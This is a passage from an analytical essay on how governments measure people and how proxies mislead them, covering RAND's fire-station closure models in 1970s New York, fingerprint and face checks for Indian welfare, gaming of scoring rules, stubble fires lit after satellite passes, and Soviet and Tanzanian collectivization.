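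The department had five years of alarm records on punch cards that nobody had analyzed, and cleaning them up took months. Unlike the remote planners in Scott's history, the researchers also rode to fires, slept in firehouses and sat with dispatchers.

The city wanted fewer deaths and less damage, but deaths are too rare to show whether moving one fire engine has helped. Carter and Ignall (1970) discussed this problem early on in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, including the use of internal performance measures as proxies for global ones. The team's main proxy was response time. In a 1975 article that Thomson (2012) quotes, RAND's researchers presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown."

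The core of the model is a piece of geometry. If a region has area $A$ and $n$ engines, each engine covers about $A/n$. Distance grows with the square root of area, so the average trip grows with the square root of $A/n$, and a department has to quadruple its engines to halve the trip. Some engines are always out on other calls, however. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* allows for this:

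$$ET = \alpha + \beta\left[\frac{A}{n - \lambda ES}\right]^{\gamma}$$

$ET$ is the expected travel time, $\lambda$ is the number of alarms per hour, and $ES$ is the expected total engine time per alarm. If six alarms an hour each take half an hour of engine time, three engines are busy on average, and the formula subtracts them from $n$. The researchers estimated $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from New York data.

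To convert distance into time, the team assumed that a fire engine accelerates, cruises and then brakes. On a short trip of distance $D$, the engine never reaches its cruising speed $v_c$, and the trip takes $2\sqrt{D/a}$, where $a$ is its acceleration. A longer trip takes $v_c/a + D/v_c$. The team tested this with stopwatches. The firefighters' union resisted at first, and some of the watches were thrown against firehouse walls. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* reports that traffic and time of day had only minor effects on average speed.

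Such a model can favor closures in busy districts. Suppose two districts each cover 16 square miles. The busy one has 16 engines, half of them out at any moment, and the quiet one has four, all available. With the constant set to one, the average trip is √(16/8), or 1.41 miles, in the busy district and √(16/4), or 2 miles, in the quiet one. If the number of engines out stays the same, closing one company lengthens the average trip by 0.10 miles in the busy district and 0.31 miles in the quiet one. An official who wants to keep the districts' averages low and equal will close the company in the busy district.

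But suppose that the busy district has ten times as many fires. Closing the busy company then adds about three times as much total travel as closing the quiet one. An official would therefore close the busy company if comparing districts, but the quiet one if counting fires. RAND's researchers knew about this choice. One of their later models let a manager balance average citywide travel time against equality between regions, and their firehouse-siting model used the past frequency of alarms at each alarm box.

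### The closures

In 1972, as alarms fell slightly and budgets tightened, the department closed six companies and permanently moved seven others. By 1978, after a severe budget crisis, it had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. Green and Kolesar report that the mayor's office asked for closings and that the department used the models to find the ones likely to do the least harm. They put the project's demonstrated savings at $5 million a year, on an operating budget of $375 million. The union and the affected neighborhoods sued, and the strength of the analysis helped the city win.

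The project also changed how dispatchers worked. In 1967 the department had put a second engine, Engine 85, in the same Bronx firehouse as the overworked Engine 82, expecting to halve Engine 82's workload. A year later they were the two busiest engines in the city. RAND's modelling found a cause that people on the spot had missed. A dispatching rule called for three engines and two ladder trucks at every alarm if they were available. In busy periods they often weren't, so the new engine mostly went to alarms that would otherwise have had fewer than three engines. The department then began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were likely to be minor, which kept more companies free for serious fires.

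Local officers took a different view of second companies. In a 1970 report, Charles Kirby, the fire chief responsible for the South Bronx, wrote that the recently added companies would absorb much of the expected rise in fires. He called fire largely a social problem and asked for a senior fire officer to sit on the city's housing and redevelopment bodies. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017) quotes the report at length. Most of the second companies closed or moved in 1972 and 1974.

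### Did the closures burn the Bronx?

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who began studying the closures in the 1970s, became RAND's most persistent critics. *A Synergism of Plagues* (Wallace, 1988) compares the city's fire service to an immunization program. A badly burned building encourages nearby landlords to abandon theirs, and the displaced tenants crowd into other old buildings, which become more likely to burn. Fast firefighting interrupts this process. Fire damage stabilized between 1968 and 1972, when the city opened some 20 new companies. Between 1972 and 1976, the city disbanded about 50 firefighting units or moved them out of high-fire areas, and the hours engine companies spent fighting building fires rose from 44,000 to 63,000.

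The timing fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations, because the cuts coincided with a recession, an exodus of residents and a collapse in property values. The fall in damage after 1976 does not help settle the matter. Wallace attributes it to a shortage of crowded housing left to burn, which may be right, but the theory can then explain both a rise and a fall in fires while the cuts remained in place.

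Even the number of closures is disputed. In *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe lists 28 regular companies disbanded between 1965 and 1977, and calculates that the Bronx gained ten and lost five. Wolfe is defending a family member, the fire chief John O'Hagan, against the journalist Joe Flood. Her period includes the expansion of the late 1960s, so a net gain for the Bronx doesn't show that the later cuts were harmless. But she documents that several of the companies Flood counts as closed had moved less than a mile.

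Response time was meant to be a proxy for fire deaths, but deaths didn't closely follow the cuts. By Wolfe's figures, 310 civilians died in fires in 1970, when the department had the most firefighters. In 1975, with about a fifth fewer firefighters, 245 died. In 1976, 289 died, compared with the 340 that the Wallaces had projected. The city lost 823,000 residents over the decade, so the death rate per person improved less than these totals suggest. Still, the evidence that the cuts destroyed housing is stronger than the evidence that they killed people in fires.

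The historian Bench Ansfield offers a rival explanation, arguing that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance, as Temple University (2025) reports in an article on Ansfield's book *Born in Flames*. Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire* describes how new public-private insurance plans offered high payouts in neighborhoods that insurers had previously refused to cover, while the buildings were losing value, so some were worth more burned than standing. One man collected $125,000 from 21 fires between 1970 and 1975, according to History News Network. The Wallaces reply that proven arson was never more than a small share of building fires. But proof required an investigation, and a fire chief whom Wolfe cites estimated in 1977 that if marshals investigated every building fire, they would find 25 to 40% to be deliberate.

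Ansfield's account also explains why other American cities burned, including many that had not used RAND's models to close fire stations. But the two explanations are compatible, because slower firefighting makes an arsonist's fire more likely to spread and to destroy the building completely.

Penguin Random House, the publisher of Flood's *The Fires*, blames RAND's models for the whole disaster and says the New York fires displaced more than 600,000 people. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* gives 500,000 for the entire country, so either the two figures count different things or one is wrong. Flood's own argument is subtler. According to New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*, he describes a "perfect storm" of a city short of money, reformers who trusted rational management, and a reassuring model. The review faults him for leaving out race.

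The Wallaces argue that race was central to the cuts, which they describe as part of a policy of "planned shrinkage", the deliberate withdrawal of services from poor Black and Puerto Rican neighborhoods. RAND sent alarm data to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, who used fire statistics in a 1970 memo proposing "benign neglect" on the issue of race. Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, openly urged planned shrinkage in 1976, after the fire department had made most of its closures. These documents show that influential people were willing to let such neighborhoods decline, but not that anyone chose which fire stations to close in order to cause that decline.

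### What the measure left out

Critics could still be right that response time was the wrong guide to closures, whatever caused the fires. The field data had gaps that mattered most in the poorest areas. Wolfe explains that the team timed companies with moderate workloads, since the busiest had no time to keep records. It also counted only trips that began at a firehouse, which left out many trips by overworked Bronx crews, who often went straight from one fire to the next. She defends the results and says that GPS data recently confirmed them. The results may well predict travel times accurately, but they don't show how much harm a delay does.

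RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) compared the damage in 115,000 building fires with the distance the first fire company traveled to each one. The study appeared after most of the fire company closures, and its data came from fires between 1968 and 1970, before any of the closures.

The formula also counts engines but not the people on them. In 1975 the department cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five, which did not change predicted travel time. Wolfe notes that during the fiscal crisis the workforce shrank by 19% and the number of companies by only 7%, and presents this as successful management. The formula therefore did not capture a large part of the cut, much as one would expect from the theorem on omitted attributes. There is no sign, however, that the model caused the department to cut crews.

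Thomson identifies a more basic problem with using response time to choose closures. Cities put fire stations where fires are common, so those areas get fast responses. When money runs out, the fast responses make the same areas look as if they have more stations than they need. Thomson mapped six fire companies that New York closed in 2003 and 20 that it proposed to close in 2011. Of the 26, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical emergencies. Thomson's article appears on the website of the fire officers' union, which had an interest in keeping stations open, but the maps used the department's own records. In the 1970s RAND tried to avoid this problem by comparing only regions with similar hazards. How well that worked depended on how accurately the hazard classes reflected the danger.

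The decision to close fire stations was political, and politics probably also affected which ones closed. Green and Kolesar acknowledge that considerations, "some overtly political", played a part, whereas Wallace says the RAND institute had overall management of the department, which seems exaggerated. Flood claims that wealthy neighborhoods kept their companies, but Wolfe counters that a Queens assemblyman's protest in 1972 failed to save one. Politics could also block harmless closures. *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (Swersey, 2018) recounts that an analysis in Trenton, New Jersey, found a way to improve protection with fewer companies, but the mayor abandoned the plan in an election year.

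Isolating the measure's effect would require comparing the actual closures with those the city would have made, for the same savings, under another rule, such as closing the companies with the fewest serious fires. Neither the Wallaces' before-and-after figures nor Wolfe's list of companies makes this comparison. On the present evidence, the cuts were mostly due to the budget and the people who set it, and using the measure probably led to too many cuts in busy neighborhoods. How much of the burning either the budget or the measure caused remains in dispute.

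### Dispatching tools in 2026

New York's fire department is building models again. In May 2026 it announced the next phase of a project with Columbia University to develop dispatching and simulation tools for medical emergencies. Columbia University's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* (2026) lists shorter ambulance transport times as one aim and emphasizes the time between a 911 call and a patient's arrival at a hospital. That interval is a better proxy than the first vehicle's travel time because it covers more of what happens to the patient, but it doesn't measure whether the patient survives or whether the nearest hospital was the right one.

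The announcement sets out plans and contains no independent measurements. The evidence on Virginia's faster permits has the same gap, since speed alone doesn't show that the decisions were as sound. A learned model would probably predict ambulance times better than a square-root formula, but people would still have to decide how to weigh a minute's delay in the Bronx against one in Queens.

A dispatching tool could also move delays from one service to another. New York merged its ambulance service into the fire department in 1996, and fire companies now answer medical calls as well. *Medical Emergencies and Large Fires*, by Wallace and Wallace, examines the effects in the Bronx and Manhattan. In RAND's formula, an engine at a medical call is unavailable for fires, so a tool could improve medical response times partly by slowing the response to fires. An evaluation would need to track both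 response times, along with deaths and injuries, separately for each neighborhood. It could compare the old and new dispatching rules by switching between them in randomly chosen weeks, a comparison the city never made in the 1970s.

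## Making people machine-readable, and how they respond

The people of the South Bronx entered RAND's records without doing anything, because the fire department counted alarms and the analysts timed engines. By contrast, a family that wants subsidized grain from a welfare program may have to supply a number, a form or a fingerprint that a computer can match to an existing record, so the family does much of the work of becoming legible. People also learn what an authority measures and change what they do, as French peasants did when they built houses with fewer windows.

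### How a missing input becomes a denial

A computer usually checks a claim by first looking for a record that matches the claimant. Names make this difficult because many people share them and clerks spell them differently, so agencies prefer a unique number. India's Aadhaar system gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The ration office then has to link that number to the family's ration card. If a clerk mistypes a digit, the search for a real family finds nothing, just as it would for an invented one.

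Incomplete forms cause similar trouble. If a formula needs income and household size and one box is blank, the program can't calculate an answer, so its designers have to decide in advance whether it will ask for the missing figure, pay provisionally or refuse. Refusing costs the agency least in the short run. An official at a counter might accept another document or ask a neighbor who the claimant is, but a computer can't do either unless someone has provided for it.

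A fingerprint or face check compares a new scan with a stored one and accepts the claimant if the similarity score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine claimants. Denying a benefit to someone entitled to it is called an exclusion error. No threshold can stop every impostor and accept every genuine claimant if some impostors match the stored scans better than some genuine claimants do.

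Small failure rates also compound. Suppose a claimant needs a correctly linked number, a working scanner, an internet connection and a successful match, and each works 98% of the time. All four work only about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), so roughly one visit in 13 ends without food. Trying again helps if failures are random: when one match in 20 fails, only one person in 8,000 will fail three times in a row. But if the failures all come from the one person in 20 whose fingerprints have been worn smooth by manual work, that person will fail every time.

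### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on what such checks do comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Licensed dealers there hand out subsidized grain each month, but some of it has long disappeared before reaching families, and the state decided to require a fingerprint check at the shop. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the government to randomize the rollout across 132 subdistricts, 87 of which got the checks first. They could then compare families with the same legal entitlements but different checks, and estimate theft by subtracting what families reported receiving from what the government had sent out.

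The fingerprint checks alone did not measurably reduce theft. A fingerprint shows a customer was in the shop, but not how much grain she carried home, so a dealer could still record 25 kilograms and hand over 20. The state also kept sending dealers their full monthly quantity whatever the machines had recorded, which let them keep any grain that nobody collected.

The average family lost little, although collecting rations became slightly more expensive. But just under a quarter of families had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began, and the value of their rations fell by about 10%. Averaged over all families, the loss is only about 2%, which an official watching the average could easily miss.

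Theft fell when the state began using the transaction records to decide how much grain to send. It subtracted the grain each dealer should still have had in stock from that dealer's next delivery. Many dealers no longer had that grain, presumably because they had already sold it, and they passed part of the shortage on to their customers. The change reached the study areas at about the same time, so the estimate of its effects compares the months before and after, which is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison.

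Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. Corruption also fell, so the reforms in Jharkhand improved more than a proxy. Whether they were worthwhile depends on how one weighs grain saved from theft against grain that poor families did not get. The state could probably have achieved a better tradeoff by starting each dealer's account from zero, instead of demanding stock that was already gone, and by allowing another form of identification when a fingerprint failed.

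### Face checks in Indian welfare since 2025

Governments use face recognition partly because worn fingerprints are hard to scan, and it needs only a phone camera. In July 2025 India's government made face checks compulsory for the take-home food that its nutrition program gives to pregnant women, new mothers and small children. Workers record deliveries in an app called Poshan Tracker, which by May 2026 had 89.3 million registered beneficiaries across every state and territory, according to IANS's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026). A 1% error rate would affect 893,000 people if everyone registered collected take-home food, but not all of them do, so the real number would be smaller.

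The checks are spreading to other benefits. Patrika's *चेहरा दिखाइए, पहचान कराइए, पांच नई पहल लागू* (2026) reports that the authority running Aadhaar has introduced face authentication for grain rations to prevent irregularities. Since 1 October, households have also needed a biometric check to refill subsidized cooking gas. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, questions how voluntary the ID remains. When several benefits depend on the same record, one bad photograph or wrong digit can cause a family to lose both its grain and its gas in the same month. Under separate paper systems, such mistakes would mostly have affected different families.

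Nobody seems to have published a count of the people whom face checks have wrongly turned away. Registration numbers don't help, because they measure how complete the records are, not how much food people get. Logs of failed scans would be more useful, but they would leave out families who had given up and stopped coming, so a researcher would have to visit them. In Shagun's *India's poorest ration-card holders may see cereal quota tied to family size*, experts criticize a draft amendment to India's food-security law for ignoring biometric failures, among other gaps.

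### Why heavier weights distort behavior more

Fingerprints are hard to change on purpose, but a score built from people's behavior gives them a reason to change the behavior. A simple model shows how far they will go. Suppose a person's score, and the payment that depends on it, rises by $b$ for each unit of changed behavior, and that a change of $x$ units costs the person $cx^2/2$. The squared term means that each further unit is harder than the one before. The person's net gain is

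$$bx - \frac{cx^2}{2}$$

One more unit adds $b - cx$ to this, so the person stops when that reaches zero, at $x = b/c$. Behavior therefore shifts further when the score gives it more weight and when it is easier to change. The score rises by $b \times b/c$, or $b^2/c$, so doubling the weight doubles the change in behavior and quadruples the inflation of the score.

If everyone had the same $c$, every score would rise by the same amount and the agency could subtract the increase. The ranking would stay correct, though each person would still have wasted $b^2/2c$ of effort. The ranking can go wrong when changing the behavior is harder for some people than for others. Suppose the weight $b$ is 2, and one applicant naturally does 10 units of the behavior and another does 8, for honest scores of 20 and 16. If $c$ is 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second, they add half a unit and four units respectively.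 Their scores become 21 and 24, which reverses their correct order.

An agency can allow for this by giving less weight to behavior that some people can cheaply change. Imagine that natural behavior indicates need perfectly and has a variance of 1. Half of the applicants can't change it at all, and the other half, who are no more or less needy, can change it with $c = 0.5$. An analyst working from old records would choose a weight of 1, which gives no error on those records. Once applicants know the rule, half of them raise their scores by 2, and even after the agency subtracts the average rise, every score is off by 1. For any weight $b$, the average squared error is

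$$(1-b)^2 + b^4$$

The first term is the error from making too little use of an informative behavior, and the second is the damage from gaming. Their total is smallest when the weight is about 0.59, where it falls to 0.29 from 1. But this rule looks worse on the old records, with an error of 0.17 instead of zero. An agency that tests its scoring rules only on past data will therefore tend to pick the one that people can game most.

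### Scoring phone users in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, use a more general version of this model to train scoring rules that anticipate gaming. In one simulation, chosen to illustrate a severe case, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behavior did not solve the problem, as the rules swung between putting too much and too little weight on the behavior easiest to change. Their own rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

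They also tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded how participants used their phones, much as Kenyan lending apps do to decide how much credit to offer. Because financial regulations ruled out real loans, the researchers paid cash rewards instead. In some weeks participants earned the same amount whatever they did, which showed their natural behavior. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen amount for one behavior, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, which showed how easily people could change it.

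Texting was by far the easiest behavior to shift. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reports that each US cent offered per text produced about 25 extra texts a week. Each cent offered per person called during the workday raised the number of people called by 0.5. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to shift behavior as someone at the 10th.

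In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some saw only that message, while others saw the whole formula in plain language, with sliders for working out what each change in behavior would pay. Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%, but that of the gaming-resistant rules by only 9.3%. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method reduces the performance lost to transparency by 59%, but the standard error is almost 19 percentage points, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

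This matters for government because the usual defense against gaming is secrecy, and a secret formula makes it hard for people to find and contest an agency's mistakes. The appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also suggests a cheaper way to build such a rule, which replaces the experiment with people's answers to hypothetical questions about how they would respond to payments. The model predicts that an income rule built this way would keep about four-fifths of the benefit when disclosed. For a rule that guessed intelligence, the predicted damage from disclosure was so small that the method had almost nothing to fix.

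The Kenyan scores were based on phone use, which explained only about 2% of the variation in participants' incomes, so even a rule that nobody could game would have misjudged many people. An agency could make a poverty score very hard to manipulate and still exclude many poor families.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Gaming means changing the measured behavior without changing what the authority cares about. The model in the previous two sections treats every response as gaming. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the counterexample of a student who prepares for an exam by studying and ends up knowing more. When the measured behavior does cause the result the authority wants, giving it more weight may be a good idea, because people who respond also improve that result.

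Some responses are better described as self-protection, in which people change what an authority can see so that it won't harm them. Tuscans who were slow to cooperate with the census of 1427 were avoiding taxes and conscription. The Jewish residents of Amsterdam would have had a far stronger reason to stay off the map of 1941. Officials may see only missing or false data in both cases, but it would be odd to call staying off that map cheating.

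In welfare, it is often hard to distinguish gaming a formula from correcting its mistakes. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning them by 16% in a later survey. A comfortable family that hides its television is gaming the targeting, the process of deciding who gets a benefit, but a poor family that hides a secondhand set may be correcting a mistake the formula would otherwise make. Manipulation can improve targeting if the people who find it easiest are the ones the program is meant for.

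Officials also game measures, sometimes for the people they serve and sometimes for themselves. In Colombia, after local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for benefits, manipulation grew to the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. The results were much worse in China, where local officials inflated their grain reports during the Great Leap Forward.

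To tell these responses apart, an agency needs a second measure that people can't change in the same way, and some idea of how much effort or money the honest alternative would have taken. Reducing the weight given to a behavior makes sense if people are gaming the measure, but it would remove a useful incentive if they were improving. If people are protecting themselves from a wrongful denial, or from a false debt like those raised by Australia's Robodebt scheme, the agency should fix the rule.

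### Farm fires and the satellite timetable

Every autumn, farmers in the northern Indian states of Punjab and Haryana have a few weeks to clear their rice fields and sow wheat. The quickest way to clear a field is to burn the leftover straw, but this is illegal, and the smoke adds to Delhi's winter smog. Authorities rely on satellites to find the fires. The satellites behind the official count, including NASA's, pass over each place at about the same local times every day, with the main daytime pass in the early afternoon. A fire lit at five o'clock may be out before the next pass.

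Official figures show a steep fall in stubble burning. Punjabi Jagran's *ਖੇਤਾਂ 'ਚ ਹੁਣ ਨਹੀਂ ਸੁਲਗ ਰਹੀ ਪਰਾਲੀ?* (2026) cites a report by the government's Indian Council of Agricultural Research that burning incidents in the two states have fallen by more than 90% in six years. A November 2026 report in the Hindi newspaper Jagran gives a fall of 95% in five years for Haryana alone and credits farmers' awareness and strict enforcement.

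Other satellite evidence contradicts this. According to Hindustan Times' *Farm fires, the missing numbers, and why real numbers are an undercount* (2026), NASA's count has missed most of the burning since 2022. India's weather satellite can detect evening fires because it stays above the same part of the Earth and takes images around the clock. However, its images are coarser and miss many small fires. Burned area is another check, because a scorched field stays visible after the fire is out. The Indian research group iForest estimated in late 2025 that the area burned had fallen by roughly a quarter to a third, and that most large fires in Punjab now began after 3 p.m.

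These estimates could hold even if everyone counted the detected fires correctly. If burning fell by 30% while the number of detected fires fell by 90%, the share of fires that satellites detect would have dropped to one-seventh of its previous level (0.1 ÷ 0.7). The decline in the official count would then be three times the actual decline in burning.

In October 2026 the central government told states to watch for stubble burning after 3 p.m., after several recent studies suggested that farmers were burning later and escaping detection, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre issues instructions for states to monitor stubble burning after 3pm* (2026). The fires that satellites missed also prompted more monitoring on the ground, Hindustan Times' *Farm fires evading satellite monitoring prompt focussed ground monitoring* (2026) reports.

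The instructions don't seem to have stopped the evening fires. India's weather satellite recorded a surge in evening burning in the four days before 1 November, when smog covered Delhi. Hindustan Times' *Delhi's smog came from farm fires lit after NASA's satellite passed* (2026) compares this with two October nights that had the same weather and far cleaner air. The comparison is only a rough control, but the smog came a week before Diwali, so the festival's fireworks are not an obvious explanation. The satellite showed another surge in burning around Diwali. Later in November, clouds blocked the satellites' view of Punjab and Haryana, which can lower the fire count even if farmers burn just as much.

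Moving the fires to the evening may have made the smoke more harmful. Air near the ground usually mixes less with the air above it after sunset, so smoke tends to stay where people breathe it. If so, the measure improved partly because farmers had switched to a more harmful time to burn.

Another Jagran article likens the farmers to the Indian scientists who hid preparations for a nuclear test from foreign satellites. The comparison probably overstates their trickery. *Punjab's Stubble-Burning Crisis Persists As Alternatives Are Costly For Small Farmers* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a worried farmer who had hired laborers to clear the straw, and attributes the continued burning to the cost of such alternatives. Some large farms could presumably afford to stop but burn anyway, which is gaming. When a small farmer burns at dusk because clearing the field would wipe out the season's profit, it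 is closer to self-protection, though the effect on the count and on Delhi's air is the same.

The cost of each option also suggests why harsher fines might not help. Suppose clearing a field without fire costs a farmer 3,000 rupees, while waiting until evening to burn it costs 200 in lost time and avoids detection. Raising the fine from 5,000 rupees to 30,000 changes nothing, because the farmer will wait until evening either way. Evening monitoring would remove that option, but a farmer who can't afford to clear the field without fire would then have to pay the fine or look for another gap in the monitoring, unless cheaper machinery made it possible to stop burning.

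The count can also give a small patch of burning straw the same weight as a large blaze. *Ahead of Delhi pollution season, CAQM asks Isro to improve stubble burning* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that India's air-quality commission asked the national space agency in September to distinguish fires by intensity. That should make the measure reflect the amount of smoke more closely. For evening fires, the states still depend heavily on villagers, who usually know whose field burned but may not want to report a neighbor who could not afford to clear it.

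## Collective farms, forced villages and grain quotas

The villagers whom Indian officials now ask about evening fires know much more about the land than who burned which field. People who farm the same ground for years learn which corner dries out first, where water stands after rain, and how much later to sow in the hollow than on the slope. A survey that assigns the whole field one soil type records none of this. Local knowledge also covers timing. Scott retells the story that Native Americans advised settlers in New England to plant corn when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Oak leaves open earlier in a warm spring and later in a cold one, so the rule adjusts to the year and the place, unlike a date in a plan.

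Farmers also plant in ways that look inefficient on paper. Beans sown among maize add nitrogen to the soil and cover the ground, but they make it hard for an inspector to estimate the yield of either crop. Cassava can stay in the ground long after it is ready to eat, which makes it a good reserve for a family. It is also hard to tax, because a collector would have to dig it up.

Average yields don't show the value of such reserves. Suppose a farm planted with maize yields 10 bags in a normal year and 2 in a dry one, while the same farm planted with sorghum yields 6 in either. If one year in four is dry, maize averages 8 bags and an even split between the two crops averages 7, so an official comparing averages would order maize everywhere. But a family that needs 4 bags a year goes hungry in every dry year if it grows only maize. If it splits the land evenly, it harvests 8 bags in normal years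 and 4 in dry ones, so it always has enough.

British officials made a similar mistake in the late 1940s, when they set out to grow groundnuts on some three million acres of Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania. By Scott's account, they relied on average rainfall, though rain there varies greatly from year to year, and on clay soils that hardened as they dried. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the land.

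### Soviet collective farms

Large, uniform farms can be useful to a government even when they grow food inefficiently. From late 1929 the Soviet state pushed its roughly 25 million peasant households into collective farms, which numbered about 250,000 by the late 1930s. Instead of guessing what each household had harvested and hidden, officials could set a delivery quota for a whole farm, send tractors and inspectors to it, and replace its chairman if the grain did not arrive.

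Official Soviet figures, which probably overstate the harvest, put grain output at about 73 million tons in 1928 and 70 million in 1931. Over the same period, the state's collections rose from about 11 million tons to 23 million, which left roughly a quarter less grain in the countryside. Peasants also slaughtered much of their livestock rather than hand it over. The famine of 1932 and 1933 killed millions of people.

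Scott concludes that the collective farm failed as a way to grow food but worked well enough as a way to take it and to control the people who grew it. Households kept small private plots, which supplied much of the country's vegetables, fruit and meat, so the collective farms depended on private farming that planners had wanted to abolish. Collectivization is a poor example of leaders being misled by a proxy, because Soviet leaders wanted grain for the cities and for export, and for some years they got it. They were willing to harm peasants to do so. A more accurate measure of peasant welfare would not have helped much, because the leaders were not trying to improve it.

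### Tanzania's planned villages

The Tanzanian campaign had more generous aims. Julius Nyerere, the first president, governed about 12 million people from more than 120 ethnic groups, most of whom lived in scattered hamlets. In 1967 he set out a program called *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood". *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in the new villages were to farm communally with modern methods and pay for their own services out of the surplus. The government also offered schools, clean water and dispensaries to attract people. Building one school for a village is cheaper than building one for every few hamlets.

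Tanzania already had villages that worked roughly like this. *Sovereignty, Socialism and Development in Postcolonial Tanzania* (Burton, 2016) reviews several histories of the period, including Leander Schneider's account of the Ruvuma Development Association. Its members joined voluntarily, made decisions together and needed little outside money, and their living standards rose quickly. But officials felt the association's independence undermined the party's leading role in development, and members of the ruling party's central committee shut it down in 1969.

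The government then turned from persuasion to force. Carlitz and colleagues date mandatory resettlement from the end of 1969, when the government set a target of completing it by 1976. Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, dates it from 1973. Officials made people leave their homes and plots, and in some places burned the houses to stop them from returning. By the end of 1976, more than 80% of the rural population lived in registered villages. Burton gives estimates of 8 to 13 million people affected. Some of them may hardly have moved, since farmers in a few regions already lived in large villages.

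According to Scott, officials preferred sites along the main roads, where they could easily reach and supervise the inhabitants. About 60% of the new villages stood on semiarid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation. Most people moved less than 8 kilometers, but a farmer whose old field was 8 kilometers away would spend four hours a day walking there and back at 4 kilometers an hour, and could not guard the crop from animals at night. A farmer who took a new field next to the village avoided the walk but had to learn a different soil.

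Food production dropped sharply, and Tanzania imported large amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Scott reports that Nyerere said the money spent on these imports would have bought a cow for every family in the country. Drought also struck in those years, so the forced villages caused only part of the shortfall, and it remains unclear how much.

### Control, ambition or haste

Scott explains villagization mainly as an attempt to turn rural people into "better objects of political control". Scattered farmers are hard to tax, count or instruct, and moving them into rows of houses beside a road makes all three easier. Lal objects that this account makes the program seem more rigid and sinister than it was, and that tracing every such failure to something generic in the modern state ignores ideology and historical circumstances. Nyerere's officials drew on Maoist China, late-colonial "self-help"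 schemes and an idealized picture of the African extended family. They told villagers to rely on themselves while promising them the services of a welfare state. Such a muddled program is hard to describe as a single high-modernist design.

Schneider places more weight on officials' belief in their own authority. Nyerere spoke of self-determination but also described peasants as backward, which gave administrators a reason to overrule them. Schneider considers the written plans mostly useless as plans and thinks their main effect was to reassure administrators that they were the modern, rational party. If that is right, officials used the simplified record less to direct the campaign than Scott suggests, and more to justify it. Burton adds the political scientist Göran Hydén's explanation that, before 1974, officials had few other means of influencing small farmers. The government had abolished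 taxes on rural households and ruled out price incentives, which it thought would increase inequality.

A more mundane part of the explanation is that national leaders wanted quick results, which in practice meant the number of people living in villages. This number didn't measure water, soil or harvests. Mid-level officials mostly gave in to the pressure, and some put up sham villages. A minister reading the totals would have had trouble telling a sham village from a real one, or a village with good fields from one without.

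The Ruvuma villages are the closest available comparison. Their members also lived together and farmed in common, but they had chosen to join and could change what did not work. Their success suggests that village life was not the main problem, though a few groups of volunteers may have been more capable or committed than the average farmer. A better test would be to examine places where people already lived in villages before the campaign. If output fell there too, compulsory communal work or low prices would be a more likely cause than bad sites and lost knowledge of the soil.

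Experiences of resettlement also varied widely. In a later book, which Burton also reviews, Lal studied three villages in the southeastern region of Mtwara and found that resettlement ranged from "minimally disruptive to extremely dramatic". Local party officials gained from it, as did some young people who wanted to escape their elders' authority. *Engendering Villagization* draws on women's recollections in the Lindi region and describes benefits of forced resettlement that lasted for decades and still sustain support for the ruling party. The women spoke in 2010 and 2014, though, and the people who fared worst in the 1970s were probably less likely to be there to interview.

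### Schools in the new villages

*Essays in Economic History and Development* (Osafo-Kwaako, 2013) estimates the campaign's effects by comparing districts. It finds that in the short run more children finished primary school, and literacy and total years of schooling rose, where a larger share of people lived in the villages. These districts still have more of some public goods, and their residents take part in community activities more often. But consumption per person is significantly lower, and people see local officials as more corrupt.

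So the villages did deliver some of what Nyerere had promised, but probably at a lasting economic cost. The size of that cost is less certain. Droughts in the 1970s made it easier to move people into villages, and one of Osafo-Kwaako's methods uses them to separate the effect of the villages from the reasons officials chose particular places. This works only if the droughts had no other lasting effect on the districts they hit. A drought that killed a family's cattle could have made the family poorer for a long time, with or without a new village.

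National policy explains part of the rise in schooling. The government rationed primary education until 1974, according to *What is the Point of Schooling* (2023), so enrollment would have risen to some extent anywhere in the country. The paper also argues that elections have rewarded Tanzanian politicians for expanding access to schooling even when quality suffers. Enrollment can therefore overstate how much children learned.

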